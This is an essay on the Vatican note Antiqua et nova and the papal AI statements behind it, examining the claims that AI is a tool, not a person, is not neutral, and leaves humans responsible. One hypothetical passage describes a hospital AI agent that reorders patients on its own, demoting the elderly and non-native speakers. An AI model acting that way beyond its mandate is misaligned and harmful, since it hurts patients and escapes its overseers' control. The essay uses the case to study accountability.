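# Antiqua et nova and the Catholic teaching that AI is a human tool

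## What Antiqua et nova is, and the Vatican statements that led to it (2020–2024)

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (Latin for "ancient and new") is a teaching document of 117 numbered paragraphs on the relationship between artificial and human intelligence. The Dicastery for Culture and Education and the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, two departments of the Vatican's central administration, issued it jointly. Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025. It is dated 28 January, the feast of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose account of the intellect it draws on. The two departments wrote it mainly for people who hand on the Catholic faith, such as parents, teachers, pastors and bishops, but hoped for other readers too (5).

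Antiqua et nova makes three central claims. AI is a tool and not a person (59), because it is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it (35). The tool is not morally neutral, because it reflects the worldview of the people who make and run it (36, 41). Only human beings can be morally responsible for what it does (39, 111).

Antiqua et nova is a "note", which ranks below an encyclical, a formal teaching letter that is among the most authoritative documents a pope regularly issues. A note comes from a dicastery, a department of the Vatican. The pope's approval gives it a share in his ordinary teaching authority but does not make it his own text. How a note ranks against a papal speech is less clear. The speech is the pope's own word, but he gives it to one audience on one occasion, and Catholics do not usually treat a speech as settling a doctrinal question. The Church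 claims authority over faith and morals, so these ranks don't help much with engineering questions, and a claim about how a language model works has to be judged on the evidence.

Little in the note was new when it appeared in January 2025. The dicasteries drew much of it from Francis's earlier statements about AI. The public history of that teaching begins in 2020 with a document that is not itself Church teaching.

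### The Rome Call

On 28 February 2020, officials and executives signed the Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) in Rome. The Rome Call's *The First Signatories* page lists Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia for the Academy, Brad Smith for Microsoft, John Kelly III for IBM, Qu Dongyu for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and Paola Pisano, then Italy's minister of innovation.

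Many others have signed the Call since. The RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis set up in 2021 and which promotes the Call, reports in its *Mission Report* (2024) that eight universities signed in October 2022 and that Jewish and Muslim leaders signed alongside Paglia in January 2023. The Holy See Press Office (2024) announced that Cisco had signed in April 2024. After another ceremony in Hiroshima that July, the Press Office reported that leaders from all the major religions had signed. Qualcomm joined in June 2025 and Salesforce in October 2025.

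The signatories of 2020 put their names to six principles:

- Transparency: AI systems must in principle be explainable.
- Inclusion: developers must consider the needs of all human beings.
- Responsibility: those who design and deploy AI must proceed with responsibility and transparency.
- Impartiality: nobody should create bias or act on it.
- Reliability: systems must work reliably.
- Security and privacy: systems must work securely and respect their users' privacy.

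The text around the list is more specific in places. The Pontifical Academy for Life asked for a "duty of explanation" covering an algorithm's purpose as well as its criteria, and for new regulation of higher-risk technologies such as facial recognition. It also wanted people to know whenever they are dealing with a machine. In a phrase close to the later teaching, the Academy described technologies that "behave like rational actors but are in no way human".

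The wording of the third principle has changed since 2020, when it described how designers and deployers should behave. The Rome Call's *The call* page now lists it as "Accountability", with the requirement that "there must always be someone who takes responsibility for what a machine does". Requiring a human being to answer for the outcome in every case is much harder to satisfy than the 2020 version and much closer to what the dicasteries taught in 2025 (44).

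The Call is a voluntary pledge. The Academy that drafted it is an advisory body to the pope, as The Wall Street Journal's *Vatican Advisory Group Issues Call for AI Ethics* (2020) noted, and a software company that signs it takes on no religious obligation. Signatories "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, but the document contains no procedure for checking compliance and no penalty for violations.

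It is unclear whether signing the Call changed anyone's conduct. The most suggestive episode came within four months and involved facial recognition, the technology that the Academy had singled out. In June 2020 IBM stopped selling it, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had signed in Rome, said that his company would not sell it to US police departments until a national law governed it. But Vanian (2020), in *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*, reported that Amazon, which had not signed, announced a one-year halt the day before Microsoft did, and that all three companies acted amid protests over racial injustice and police bias. The protests explain the timing at least as well as the Call does.

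There is very little other evidence about compliance. The RenAIssance Foundation's report for October 2022 to October 2023 covers signings, conferences and research plans, but not compliance. The organisers state on the Rome Call website that endorsement brings signatories real costs and industrial commitments, which may be true, but this is their own description. No public audit or study appears to have compared signatories' conduct before and after they signed.

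Nobody enforces the Call's pledges, and The Next Web, a technology news site, placed it among the corporate programmes accused of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism and hold off regulation. Five years after the signing, *Beyond Algorethics* (2025), a paper on the recommender systems that choose what people see online, still lists turning the Call's principles into concrete design methods as a significant challenge. The Call is therefore good evidence of what a wide range of institutions were willing to say about AI, but not of what they did.

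### The World Day of Peace message for 2024

Francis did not think pledges were enough either. Popes issue a message each year for the World Day of Peace on 1 January, and Francis (2023) devoted the 2024 message, *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, to AI. He wrote that it is not sufficient to presume that the people who design algorithms will act ethically, and that societies need bodies that examine the ethical issues and protect those whom AI affects (2). He also asked the world's governments for "a binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI (8).

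The message also made arguments that the Call had not. Francis wrote that research and innovation are not "neutral", because the directions they take reflect the values of the people and cultures behind them. He called AI devices "socio-technical systems", meaning that their effects depend not only on their technical design but also on the aims of their owners and developers and the situations in which people use them (2). He also described them as "fragmentary", because they can imitate or reproduce only certain functions of human intelligence.

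He wrote that human beings will continue to determine the purpose and meaning of what machines do, but that the criteria behind particular decisions may become less clear and producers may find it easier to evade their obligations (4). Responsibility would stay with humans, but it could become harder to tell which ones. He did not yet ask for a ban on autonomous weapon systems, but he said they "can never be morally responsible subjects", so humans must keep "adequate, meaningful and consistent" oversight of them (6).

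### The G7 address

On 14 June 2024, in Borgo Egnazia in southern Italy, Francis became the first pope to address a summit of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies (White, 2024). He read only part of his text aloud because of time limits, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) report *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, but the full version went into the official record. The speech is his most developed statement on AI before the note, which draws on it heavily.

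Francis (2024), in *An exciting and fearsome tool*, began with the simplest version of the tool view, that AI is "above all else a tool" and that the good or harm it brings will depend on its use, as with every tool humans have made. His examples were flint knives, which our ancestors used both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other, and nuclear fusion, which could supply clean energy or reduce the planet to ashes.

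He then qualified the comparison, saying that AI is a more complex tool and "I would almost say" a tool *sui generis* (one of its own kind). The person holding a knife controls it, and whether it does good depends on that person alone. AI can adapt on its own to the task someone gives it and, if its designers build it that way, can "make choices independent of the person" to reach the goal. A little later he added that the good use of advanced AI, at least, will not be "fully under the control of either the users or the programmers", especially since AI programs will probably soon communicate directly with one another to improve their performance.

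People who call something a tool usually mean that humans made it, that it serves purposes humans gave it, and that its user controls what it does. Francis kept the first two claims but gave up much of the third, which is a large concession because the knife argument depends on it. If the user alone determines whether the knife does good or harm, it makes sense to hold the user alone to account. Once neither the user nor the programmer fully determines the result, it is no longer obvious whom to hold to account, and calling the thing a tool does not settle the matter.

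Francis answered by distinguishing between choosing and deciding. A machine can make "a technical choice among several possibilities", using either well-defined criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding". He described a decision as the more strategic part of a choice, one that demands a practical evaluation, and linked it to *phronesis*, the Greek philosophers' word for practical wisdom. He added that an ethical decision takes account of the outcomes, the values at stake and the duties that follow from those values. A navigation program can choose the faster of two roads, but whether to abandon the trip and help someone at the roadside would be a decision in his sense.

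The distinction is useful, but Francis stated it more than he argued for it. Engineers can build a program that ranks options by the duties and values it is given, and its output might look just like the result of a practical evaluation. Anyone who says the program still has not decided anything needs an account of what happens in a person who decides, and a reason to think the program lacks it. Francis pointed to the heart and to wisdom, and the dicasteries attempted a fuller account in Antiqua et nova the following January.

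He also said that decision-making "must always be left to the human person", which is an odd thing to require if machines are unable to decide. The most plausible reading is that he feared people would let a machine's output stand in place of a human decision, even though the machine had decided nothing.

His main example is a program that helps judges decide whether to grant home confinement to prison inmates. It predicts how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, using categories such as the type of offence, behaviour in prison and psychological assessment, and it may have access to the prisoner's ethnic origin, education and credit rating. The judge still formally makes the decision, but Francis said the method sometimes risks handing a machine "the last word concerning a person's future".

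Francis had two complaints about this. The first is that the categories may carry prejudice, so that belonging to an ethnic group, or having failed to pay a parking fine years ago, affects the outcome. The makers of a particular system can look for this defect and reduce it, at least to some extent. The second, which is harder to meet, is that human beings are always developing and can surprise us, which a machine "cannot take into account". This would apply even to an unbiased and well-calibrated score, since the score reflects how often people with similar records reoffend, and the prisoner may be about to change. It is a real moral point about mercy but an incomplete argument for human judges, who also predict from records, carry prejudices, and are not always open to surprise. Francis named no particular program and did not compare machines with judges. His example shows only that a person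 can keep the formal power to decide and stop exercising it.

He was harder on weapons than he had been six months earlier, when he had asked for human oversight in the peace message. He now urged the leaders to reconsider the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and strike targets without direct human intervention, and "ultimately ban their use". He said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." By his own definition a machine can choose, in the technical sense, so he is prohibiting killing by machine choice rather than calling it impossible or meaningless. The prohibition makes sense only if such weapons do select among possible targets.

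Francis had good reason to tell the G7 that "no innovation is neutral", since every technology enables some people to act and prevents others from acting, and so arranges power between them. This seems to conflict with his opening remark that benefit and harm depend on use, but the two are compatible if design makes some uses easier than others. His account of generative AI was weaker. He said that such systems search big data for information and put it together in the required style, and do not develop new analyses or concepts. That describes a search engine better than a language model, which computes its text from patterns it learned in training, and the claim that these systems produce nothing new has not held up.

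He ended by welcoming the Rome Call and its "algor-ethics", his word for building ethical principles into algorithms, as a platform that cultures, religions, international organisations and companies could share even where they rank values differently. But he told the leaders that politics was responsible for creating the conditions for AI to be used well.

### What the note took from these texts

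In *Antiqua et nova*, the dicasteries relied heavily on the two papal texts, citing the peace message and the G7 address in at least fourteen footnotes each. From the message they quoted, among other things, the warning about jobs (§68), the refusal to identify a person with a set of data (§94) and the passage on weapons' lack of moral judgment (§100). From the G7 address they took the sentence on choosing and deciding (§46) and the line that no machine should choose to take a life (§100). The note's 117 paragraphs don't mention the Rome Call by name. The nearest link is in footnotes 2 and 108, which cite the speech that Francis prepared for the Pontifical Academy for Life on the day of the signing.

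*Antiqua et nova* also cites the G7 address for the phrase "a tool, not a person" (59), which Francis did not use there. The phrase combines two separate statements from the speech, that AI is above all a tool and that it "is not another human being", and leaves out his term *sui generis*. Yet the note cites the same speech earlier to support the statement that AI systems can adapt to new situations and suggest solutions their programmers never anticipated (8).

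## January 2025: why the note says AI does not think and is not a person

The case for calling AI "a tool, not a person" (59) rests on paragraphs 7 to 35 of *Antiqua et nova*, where the Vatican dicasteries compared two meanings of the word "intelligence". Their argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI researchers use "intelligence" functionally. A system counts as intelligent if it performs the tasks that intelligence performs, however it does so (10–11).
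2. In a human being, intelligence is a faculty of the whole person (10, 26).
3. That faculty combines a direct grasp of truth with step-by-step reasoning (14). It works through a body (16–17), develops in relationships (18–20) and seeks truth beyond anything useful (21–23, 29).
4. AI performs tasks by computing on data. It has no body, no relationships of this kind and no openness to truth (30–33).
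5. Something that only reproduces the outputs of a faculty does not have the faculty.
6. So AI is a product of human intelligence and not an artificial form of it (35).

The conclusion depends on premise 5, which the dicasteries left unstated. People who hold the functional view think performing the tasks is all there is to being intelligent. They can accept nearly everything the dicasteries wrote about human beings and still conclude that AI thinks.

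The functional view is as old as the field. John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who organised the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, asked researchers to make a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human (7). The dicasteries also cite the Turing test, which a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human's (11). They objected that the test covers only certain intellectual tasks and ignores how the machine produces its answers, but they did not predict that machines would fail it. Erika Johnson of the University of California reports that, in a March 2025 study by researchers in San Diego, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

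The dicasteries drew on Aquinas to describe human intelligence. He distinguished *intellectus*, grasping a truth directly, from *ratio*, reasoning towards it step by step, as two modes of one intelligence (14). A person sees at once that a whole is greater than any of its parts, but has to work out that there is no largest prime number. Reasoning depends on grasping, because nobody could finish a proof without simply seeing that one step follows from another. The dicasteries suggested that Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* echoes parts of this distinction (footnote 18), but the comparison doesn't support their contrast between humans and AI, because much of Kahneman's fast thinking is automatic pattern recognition, which neural networks do well.

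The note's conclusion that AI is a product of human intelligence, not a form of it, is weaker than it looks. Few people would claim that AI is a form of *human* intelligence, and being a product of intelligence does not rule out being intelligent. In Catholic teaching God made human beings, and nobody infers from this that they cannot think. The more controversial claim, in paragraph 12, is that AI can perform tasks but lacks "the ability to think". Premises about the body cannot establish this on their own, because a body may be essential to human intelligence but not to intelligence in general. Aquinas, for example, believed that angels are intelligent and have no bodies. An essay in Public Discourse (2025) uses his angels to make the same point about theories of intelligence that take humans as the model.

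In footnote 10, the dicasteries considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. They wrote that even if it "were to appear truly intelligent, it would still remain functional in nature". No improvement in performance would therefore change their verdict. In footnote 12, they accepted talk of machines "thinking" if it means calculation and not critical thinking, and added that human thought "eludes programming and transcends constraints".

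That last remark implies a limit on what computers can do, which the computer scientist William Rapaport questions in *Will AI Succeed?*. He argues that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thought is beyond computation, and that no such argument has won general acceptance. Computer scientists do accept similar proofs about other problems, such as the proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Rapaport's argument does not show that all thought is computable, but it leaves footnote 12 with only metaphysical support.

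### Human worth, empathy and idols

The dicasteries also had a moral reason for resisting the functional view. They feared that people who equate human minds with AI will come to value one another for the work they can do (34). If intelligence were only performance and human worth rested on intelligence, an unborn child or an unconscious patient would be worth less than a healthy adult, and a good enough machine might be worth more than any of them. The dicasteries instead based dignity on creation in the image of God, so it does not depend on what a person can do.

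This worry about how people behave is reasonable, but it is not evidence that the functional view is false. It also depends on the assumption that worth rests on intelligence. A functionalist can reject that assumption as firmly as the dicasteries do, and if dignity does not depend on ability, an intelligent machine does not diminish it.

The dicasteries applied their argument to relationships in paragraphs 59 to 63. They wrote that no AI application can "genuinely experience empathy", because an emotion is a way a whole person relates to the world, with the body playing a central role (61). They drew on the philosopher Edith Stein to describe empathy as grasping what another person is living through while keeping self and other distinct. They worried that children who talk to chatbots may come to treat relationships as transactions and teachers as dispensers of information (60). They also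 wrote that people should never misrepresent AI as a person, and that doing so to defraud someone is a grave wrong (62).

The rule against deception doesn't depend on the rest of the argument. Someone who believed a chatbot had feelings could still object to a company passing it off as human. The claim about empathy is easier to challenge. Thomas Banchoff of Georgetown University, who mostly supports the note, wrote in Commonweal in 2025 that the claim "seems true now" but that whether it will remain true is "far from certain".

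The dicasteries then wrote that some people look to AI for the meaning that only God can give (104–106). AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but do not speak, because AI can speak, or at least gives "the illusion of doing so" (105). But humans make it, train it on human material and keep it running, so anyone who worships it is really worshipping humanity. This argument would still hold if AI could think, since Catholics may not worship an intelligent creature either.

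### The functional view and the Thomist reply

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that it does. They define general intelligence by breadth of ability across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth, meaning strong performance in each. Their main argument is that fairness requires judging machines by the same evidence we use for people. We infer other people's understanding from their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads.

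They also deny that intelligence needs a body. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy site Daily Nous, quotes two of their examples: the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and a disembodied alien talking by radio. Hawking is a poor example because, as one reader objected, he had a body and had lived a human life in it. The alien is a better example, and a follower of Aquinas can't easily dismiss it, since he already believes in angels, which have intelligence but no bodies.

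Edward Feser, a philosopher in Aquinas's tradition, replied in Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026) that the definition fits a good imitation as well as the real thing, just as "a yellow metal" fits both gold and pyrite. He argued that skill at mathematics and language results from intelligence but does not constitute it. Similarly, water is clear and liquid at room temperature because of its chemical composition, but heavy water can have the same features despite a different composition. For Feser, intelligence consists in forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He argued that computers respond only to the physical properties of symbols, not their meanings, so improving their output only improves the imitation.

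Feser is right that good output does not by definition amount to intelligence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued in a comment on Daily Nous that a large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. But the argument about symbols would also apply to brains. Neurons respond to electrical and chemical signals and not to meanings, yet people understand what they read. So working by physical properties does not rule out understanding, unless something in human thought is not physical.

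Aquinas thought that something was, and Klima (2022), in *Language and Intelligence, Artificial vs. Natural*, reconstructs his reasoning:

- A natural representation in a material medium, such as the pattern an egg makes on the retina, is always of one particular thing, because the medium records where and when that thing acted on it.
- Some of our concepts are universal. The concept of an egg covers every possible egg, including those that nobody has seen.
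- So these concepts are not in a material medium, and the intellect that holds them is immaterial.

Every computer is material. Klima concludes that AI can only reprocess concepts that humans have already produced and "will never form new concepts".

The fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan objected to the first step. A thirsty horse wants water, and any bucket will do, so a purely material power seems able to relate to something general. Klima answers that the horse is merely indifferent between buckets. A photograph of an egg may not reveal which egg it shows, but it is still a picture of one egg and not a concept of eggs. The distinction is fair, but a trained neural network is not much like a photograph, because training adjusts it to what many examples have in common, and it can then recognise eggs that were not in its training data. That looks a lot like the general information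 that Klima thinks no material process can extract. He can reply that the network gets its categories from the people who wrote or labelled its training data. The dispute would then be about whether AI ever gets beyond the categories those people already had.

### Which claims evidence can test

The dicasteries made some claims about AI that evidence could refute and others that no AI performance could disprove. Their description of AI as mostly "narrow" systems, each built for a specific task (8–9), is of the first kind. It was already dated in January 2025, when a single chatbot could translate, write code and answer legal questions.

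The statement that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (32) is harder to classify. If moral discernment means giving moral advice as sound as a thoughtful person's, researchers can compare AI's advice with people's, and the word "currently" suggests that the dicasteries thought the answer might change. If it means listening to a conscience, comparing answers will not settle whether AI can do it. Tabaczek makes a similar distinction in *Virtuous AI?*. He thinks AI might have virtue if virtue is only a stable and reliable disposition that makes the agent better at what it does, but he thinks it highly unlikely that AI could have virtue in Aquinas's fuller sense.

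No test could support or refute footnote 10, or the claim that AI's empathy is never genuine. Such claims may still be true, but their defenders cannot then use AI's mistakes as evidence for them. Feser comes close to doing this when he treats how easily people trip up AI programs as a sign that the programs don't understand, and then treats every improvement as a more convincing simulation.

The note's claim that AI is "fundamentally confined to a logical-mathematical framework, which imposes inherent limitations" (31) is the best one to test, because a recent result in mathematics provides a test. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that certain zeros of what is now called the zeta function all lie on a single line, which has consequences for how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved this Riemann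 hypothesis working with Claude, the company's AI system. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he released about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. The next day independent mathematicians announced that several checkers had confirmed all the steps. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop", ran to more than 250,000 pages.

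A proof in Lean lies entirely within a logical-mathematical framework, so the result is compatible with AI being confined to one. But it undermines the suggestion that this confinement is much of a handicap in intellectual work. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, expects people to remember the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in arguably the hardest of mental endeavours. In February Chen and colleagues had put revolutionary scientific breakthroughs in the top of three tiers of evidence, which few humans reach, and Johnson reported that AI models had met only the lower two. Nine months later there was a good case that a model had reached the top tier.

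The proof also bears on *intellectus* and *ratio*. Checking it takes only *ratio*, since every line follows from earlier ones by rule. But a prover searching for it can take far more permissible steps at each point than anyone could try, and when a human mathematician picks the promising one, people credit insight. Alpöge can hardly have supplied all the insight for a proof that he could not put into readable form. So either Claude has something of *intellectus* or a machine can do much of what *intellectus* does without having it. No one can tell which from the output, as footnote 10 implies, but a Thomist can no longer argue that discoveries like this require *intellectus* at every step.

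Maudlin's look-up table also helps less here, because someone who already knows the answers has to fill it in, and nobody knew this one. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) made fun of a 2021 label that describes language models as machines that only recombine their training text. Humans still built Claude, trained it and set it the problem, so Claude remains a product of human intelligence in the plain causal sense of paragraph 35.

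The proof's unreadability is more favorable to the dicasteries' view. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, holds that mathematicians ultimately want understanding as well as true statements, and they now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. But this is a fact about human readers and doesn't show whether Claude understood anything.

Klima's prediction is hard to test this way. A proof of this length probably contains many definitions that nobody had written before. But Klima counts a concept as new only if its meaning does not come from combining older ones, and Lean's users build definitions from what is already there by fixed rules. By that standard Claude formed no new concepts, and neither does a human mathematician working in Lean. Klima also thinks that AI cannot make the fresh analogies by which scientists apply old words to new ideas. Evidence could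 count against that claim, but 17 million lines of code are unlikely to provide it.

### Whether machines could be conscious

The dicasteries wrote that understanding meaning and being creative depend on "a personal subjectivity" to be fully realised (footnote 40). Their case therefore assumes that AI has no inner experience, which they did not argue for at any length. Someone who thinks machine consciousness is an open question can agree that AI lacks a human body and history, and still ask how the dicasteries know it has no inner experience. There is no agreed explanation of why brains are conscious, so nobody can check whether a machine has what consciousness requires.

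Banchoff, in Commonweal, answers that the sceptics have their own articles of faith, including that intelligence arises solely from the physical operations of the brain and that enough computation might produce self-awareness. But he concedes that if scientists someday explain consciousness and free will in material terms and reproduce them in machines, "the gulf between human and machine intelligence may close". Unlike footnote 10, he makes the difference depend partly on future discoveries.

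A stricter Thomist would not concede this. Aristotle treated mind as a power of living things, a view that Public Discourse counts among the main influences on Aquinas. On this view, a computer is assembled from parts and contains no living subject to have the experience. The reply is consistent, but it will not persuade people who are unsure whether a machine could be conscious, because they will be just as unsure that only living things can be.

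### Catholic critics of the contrast

Some Catholic scholars think the dicasteries drew the line between human intelligence and AI too sharply. Delio (2025), in *Too little, too late*, warned of "categorical fundamentalism", the assumption that our present categories capture every possible form of intelligence. She would treat intelligence as a spectrum of capacities that different systems have in different forms. Thomists answer that a spectrum assumes what is in dispute. In *AI and the Vatican*, a sympathetic commentator called the difference "one of substance, not of degree" and compared AI to a high-speed train, which outruns any walker but still needs someone to decide where it should go. The comparison illustrates who should choose the destination, but it doesn't show that the train could not think. Delio's alternative also comes with a theology in which God "achieves reality" through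 evolution, which many Catholics who share her doubts about the contrast will not accept.

Mark Graves, who trained in computer science and theology, stayed closer to the note in AI and Faith's *Human, Artificial, and Emergent Intelligence* (2025). He agrees that AI differs from human intelligence, but argues that hardware, software and robots give it a different kind of embodiment, which the dicasteries should not dismiss as morally irrelevant. He also asks who is entitled to call another person's relationship with an AI inauthentic if that person entered it knowingly. A Thomist can reply that a server is not a living body and that a relationship needs two subjects. These replies do not answer Graves's practical point that AI systems already act in the world and so need moral guidance built into them, whether or not they can discern anything. The dicasteries gave this need less attention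 than the question of what AI cannot be.

The social ethicist Alexander Filipović (2025) of the University of Vienna criticised the human side of the contrast. He argued that people only ever approach the true and the good with the help of technologies and other tools of knowledge, so there is no purely human access to reality to contrast with the machine's. The dicasteries could accept much of this, since they counted technical ability as part of what it means to be human (2), and a Thomist would add that when an astronomer uses a telescope, it is the astronomer who sees. But mathematicians rely on Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and on the programs that checked it, even though none of them can yet follow the proof from beginning to end.

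## January 2025: why the note says AI is not neutral and humans stay responsible

If AI is a product of human intelligence, then human choices shape it and people are responsible for its results. The Vatican dicasteries developed both points in paragraphs 36 to 48 of *Antiqua et nova*, then applied them to medicine, war and other fields.

### How a tool can fail to be neutral

Many people think a tool is neither good nor bad until somebody uses it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), a paper on AI programs that attack computer systems to find their weak points, describes this as the traditional view in philosophy. On this view, a hospital can judge whether its software is ethical just by looking at what its staff do with it.

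*Antiqua et nova* says that people can direct AI, like anything else they create, to good or bad ends, and that a moral evaluation has to take account of how they do so (40). It says people should also judge the means a system uses and the "overall vision and understanding of the human person" built into it (41–42).

Suppose a company builds software to find the patients who most need extra care. Its designers train it to predict how much each patient will cost, because sick people usually cost more. Patients who could never afford to see a doctor have cost very little, however ill they are, so the software ranks them near the bottom. The end was good, but using cost as a stand-in for illness was a bad means to it. The software also reflects a view of the person in which someone's need is whatever others have already spent on them. Even a well-meaning nurse who uses it will send help to the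 wrong people.

The Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture brought together the group of scholars who wrote *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025). The book argues that such pictures of people are common in commercial technology. One is behaviourism, which explains people by what they do and ignores their inner lives. A company that holds this view has little reason to distinguish persuading its users from steering them.

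A defender of neutrality can reply that people, not the hospital software, made the bad choice. The dicasteries would agree, since they think only people can do wrong. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how early moral judgement can begin. If it can begin with the design, regulators may reject a system before anyone has misused it. The dicasteries wanted this for some technologies, and called for a stand against all those that "inherently threaten human life and dignity" (103).

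Antiqua et nova is less convincing on where the built-in values come from. It says that technological products reflect the worldview of their "developers, owners, users, and regulators" (41), but these groups often disagree, and a system that learns from data can acquire a bias that none of them holds. The designers in the example need not believe that poor patients matter less for their software to favour richer ones. The software still isn't neutral, but it is harder to identify who is at fault.

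### Why only humans can be responsible

The dicasteries wrote that, between a human and a machine, only the human is a moral agent, a subject who "exercises freedom in his or her decisions and accepts their consequences", guided by conscience (39). They also wrote that "full moral causality" belongs only to personal agents (44). A falling branch can cause a death, but it isn't the moral cause because it can't act freely or understand what it is doing. The dicasteries later wrote that only the human person can be morally responsible (111), which rules out reading "full" to mean that AI has a lesser share of moral causality. They quoted the philosopher Nicholas Berdyaev, who thought it "unworthy to transfer responsibility from man to a machine".

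*Antiqua et nova* therefore says that people must be able to identify who bears responsibility for an AI process, and that there must be accountability at each stage of a decision made with AI (44). Responsibility starts with those who develop, produce, manage and oversee a system, and users share that responsibility. Anyone who gives AI a task and follows its results remains responsible for the power they have delegated (46).

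To get from the definition to the rules, the dicasteries also need the premise that the people who build and use AI understand and control it well enough to answer for it. Without that premise, even if only humans can be responsible, there may be things AI does for which nobody is responsible, as is often the case with floods.

### A hospital that ranks its patients

In many ordinary cases they do. Suppose a hospital has two hundred patients who need heart surgery but only twenty places, and buys an AI system to rank the patients. One ranked near the bottom dies waiting. The dicasteries did not discuss a case like this, but their rules divide the responsibility roughly as follows.

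| Who | What they chose | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The training data, and what the system counts as need | Bias they could have found, and limits they knew about but did not disclose (46, 75) |
| Hospital managers | To buy the system, and what to use it for | Ranking patients mainly by cost or efficiency (75), and leaving doctors no time to check |
| Doctors | Whom to treat | Every treatment decision, including a decision to follow the ranking (46, 74) |
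| Regulators | Which systems hospitals may use, and on what terms | Rules that keep the companies and the hospital accountable (43, 46) |

The dicasteries regarded rationing by cost or efficiency as a particularly bad case of the "technocratic paradigm" (75), Pope Francis's name for deciding every question by efficiency, control and profit. The managers' choice therefore matters at least as much as the programmers'. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Antiqua et Nova*, a commentary from FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic medical associations, holds developers and end users responsible for abuses. This leaves out the managers who decided what the ranking was for, unless they count as end users.

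The strictest rule applies to the doctors. Decisions about treatment "must always remain with the human person" and nobody should ever delegate them to AI (74). The doctors may consult the ranking but must make the decision themselves. What this requires is less clear when a doctor has two minutes for each patient and cannot see why the system put someone last. *Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) raises the same problem about fighter pilots who rely on a computer to tell friend from foe. The pilot makes the final decision, but it is doubtful that we can hold the pilot responsible for the result if the computer was wrong.

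More checking would help, but sometimes nobody is available to do it. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) discussed a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and pointed out that nobody would need the program if an expert could check every diagnosis. The dicasteries hoped AI would extend good care to isolated patients (paragraph 72), but where doctors are scarce, this hope is hard to reconcile with their rule in paragraph 74.

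Dividing responsibility among so many people also has a drawback, because four groups that are each responsible for part of a death may each feel responsible for very little of it. Scherz and Green warn that large bureaucracies separate people from the effects of their choices, until no one seems to be behind an action.

### When the system chooses its own steps

Suppose the hospital replaces the ranking system with an AI agent, a program that takes a goal and chooses its own steps towards it. The managers give it access to the appointments calendar and the patients' messages, and tell it to shorten the average wait. The agent finds that patients who are slow to reply hold up the queue, so it moves them down, a step nobody asked for or thought of. Many of these patients are old or don't speak the local language.

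Scherz and Green hold that an AI agent chooses only means, while humans set the ends. The managers would then still answer for the goal, and a crude target like average waiting time does make this sort of harm more likely. But the dicasteries required people to judge means as well as ends (41), and here the harm to patients comes from the means. By letting the agent choose the means, the hospital has handed over part of the judgment that the dicasteries assigned to humans.

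Responsibility becomes harder to assign as more people and programs become involved. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may act on standing instructions, a user's request, text it generated itself, results from its software tools and messages from other agents. No single person controls all of these. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that under current designs responsibility for such systems is "neither clearly attributable nor enforceable", and leaves open whether it should fall on the owner, the user who triggered the action or the organisation that deployed the agent. If our hospital's agent reordered its list in response to a message from another hospital's agent, the dicasteries' rules would still require someone to answer for the change but would not specify who.

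*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) defends a view close to the dicasteries'. It describes agentic AI as delegated human agency, and argues that when an agent exceeds its limits, humans have failed to contain it, but the machine has not gained agency. This seems right about our hospital, where someone could have stopped the agent from reordering the list without approval. But a design failure is somebody's fault only if a careful designer could have avoided it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* similarly suggests that whoever delegates a task answers for the agent's *foreseeable* actions. The dicasteries put no such limit on responsibility for delegated power.

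### The responsibility gap

The main objection to the dicasteries' position is that machines can cause harm for which no human can fairly be blamed. Matthias called this the responsibility gap. He held that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. If the machine works as the manual describes, the operator is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the maker is. A machine that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so no manual can describe what it will do, and neither the maker nor the operator has enough control to be blamed.

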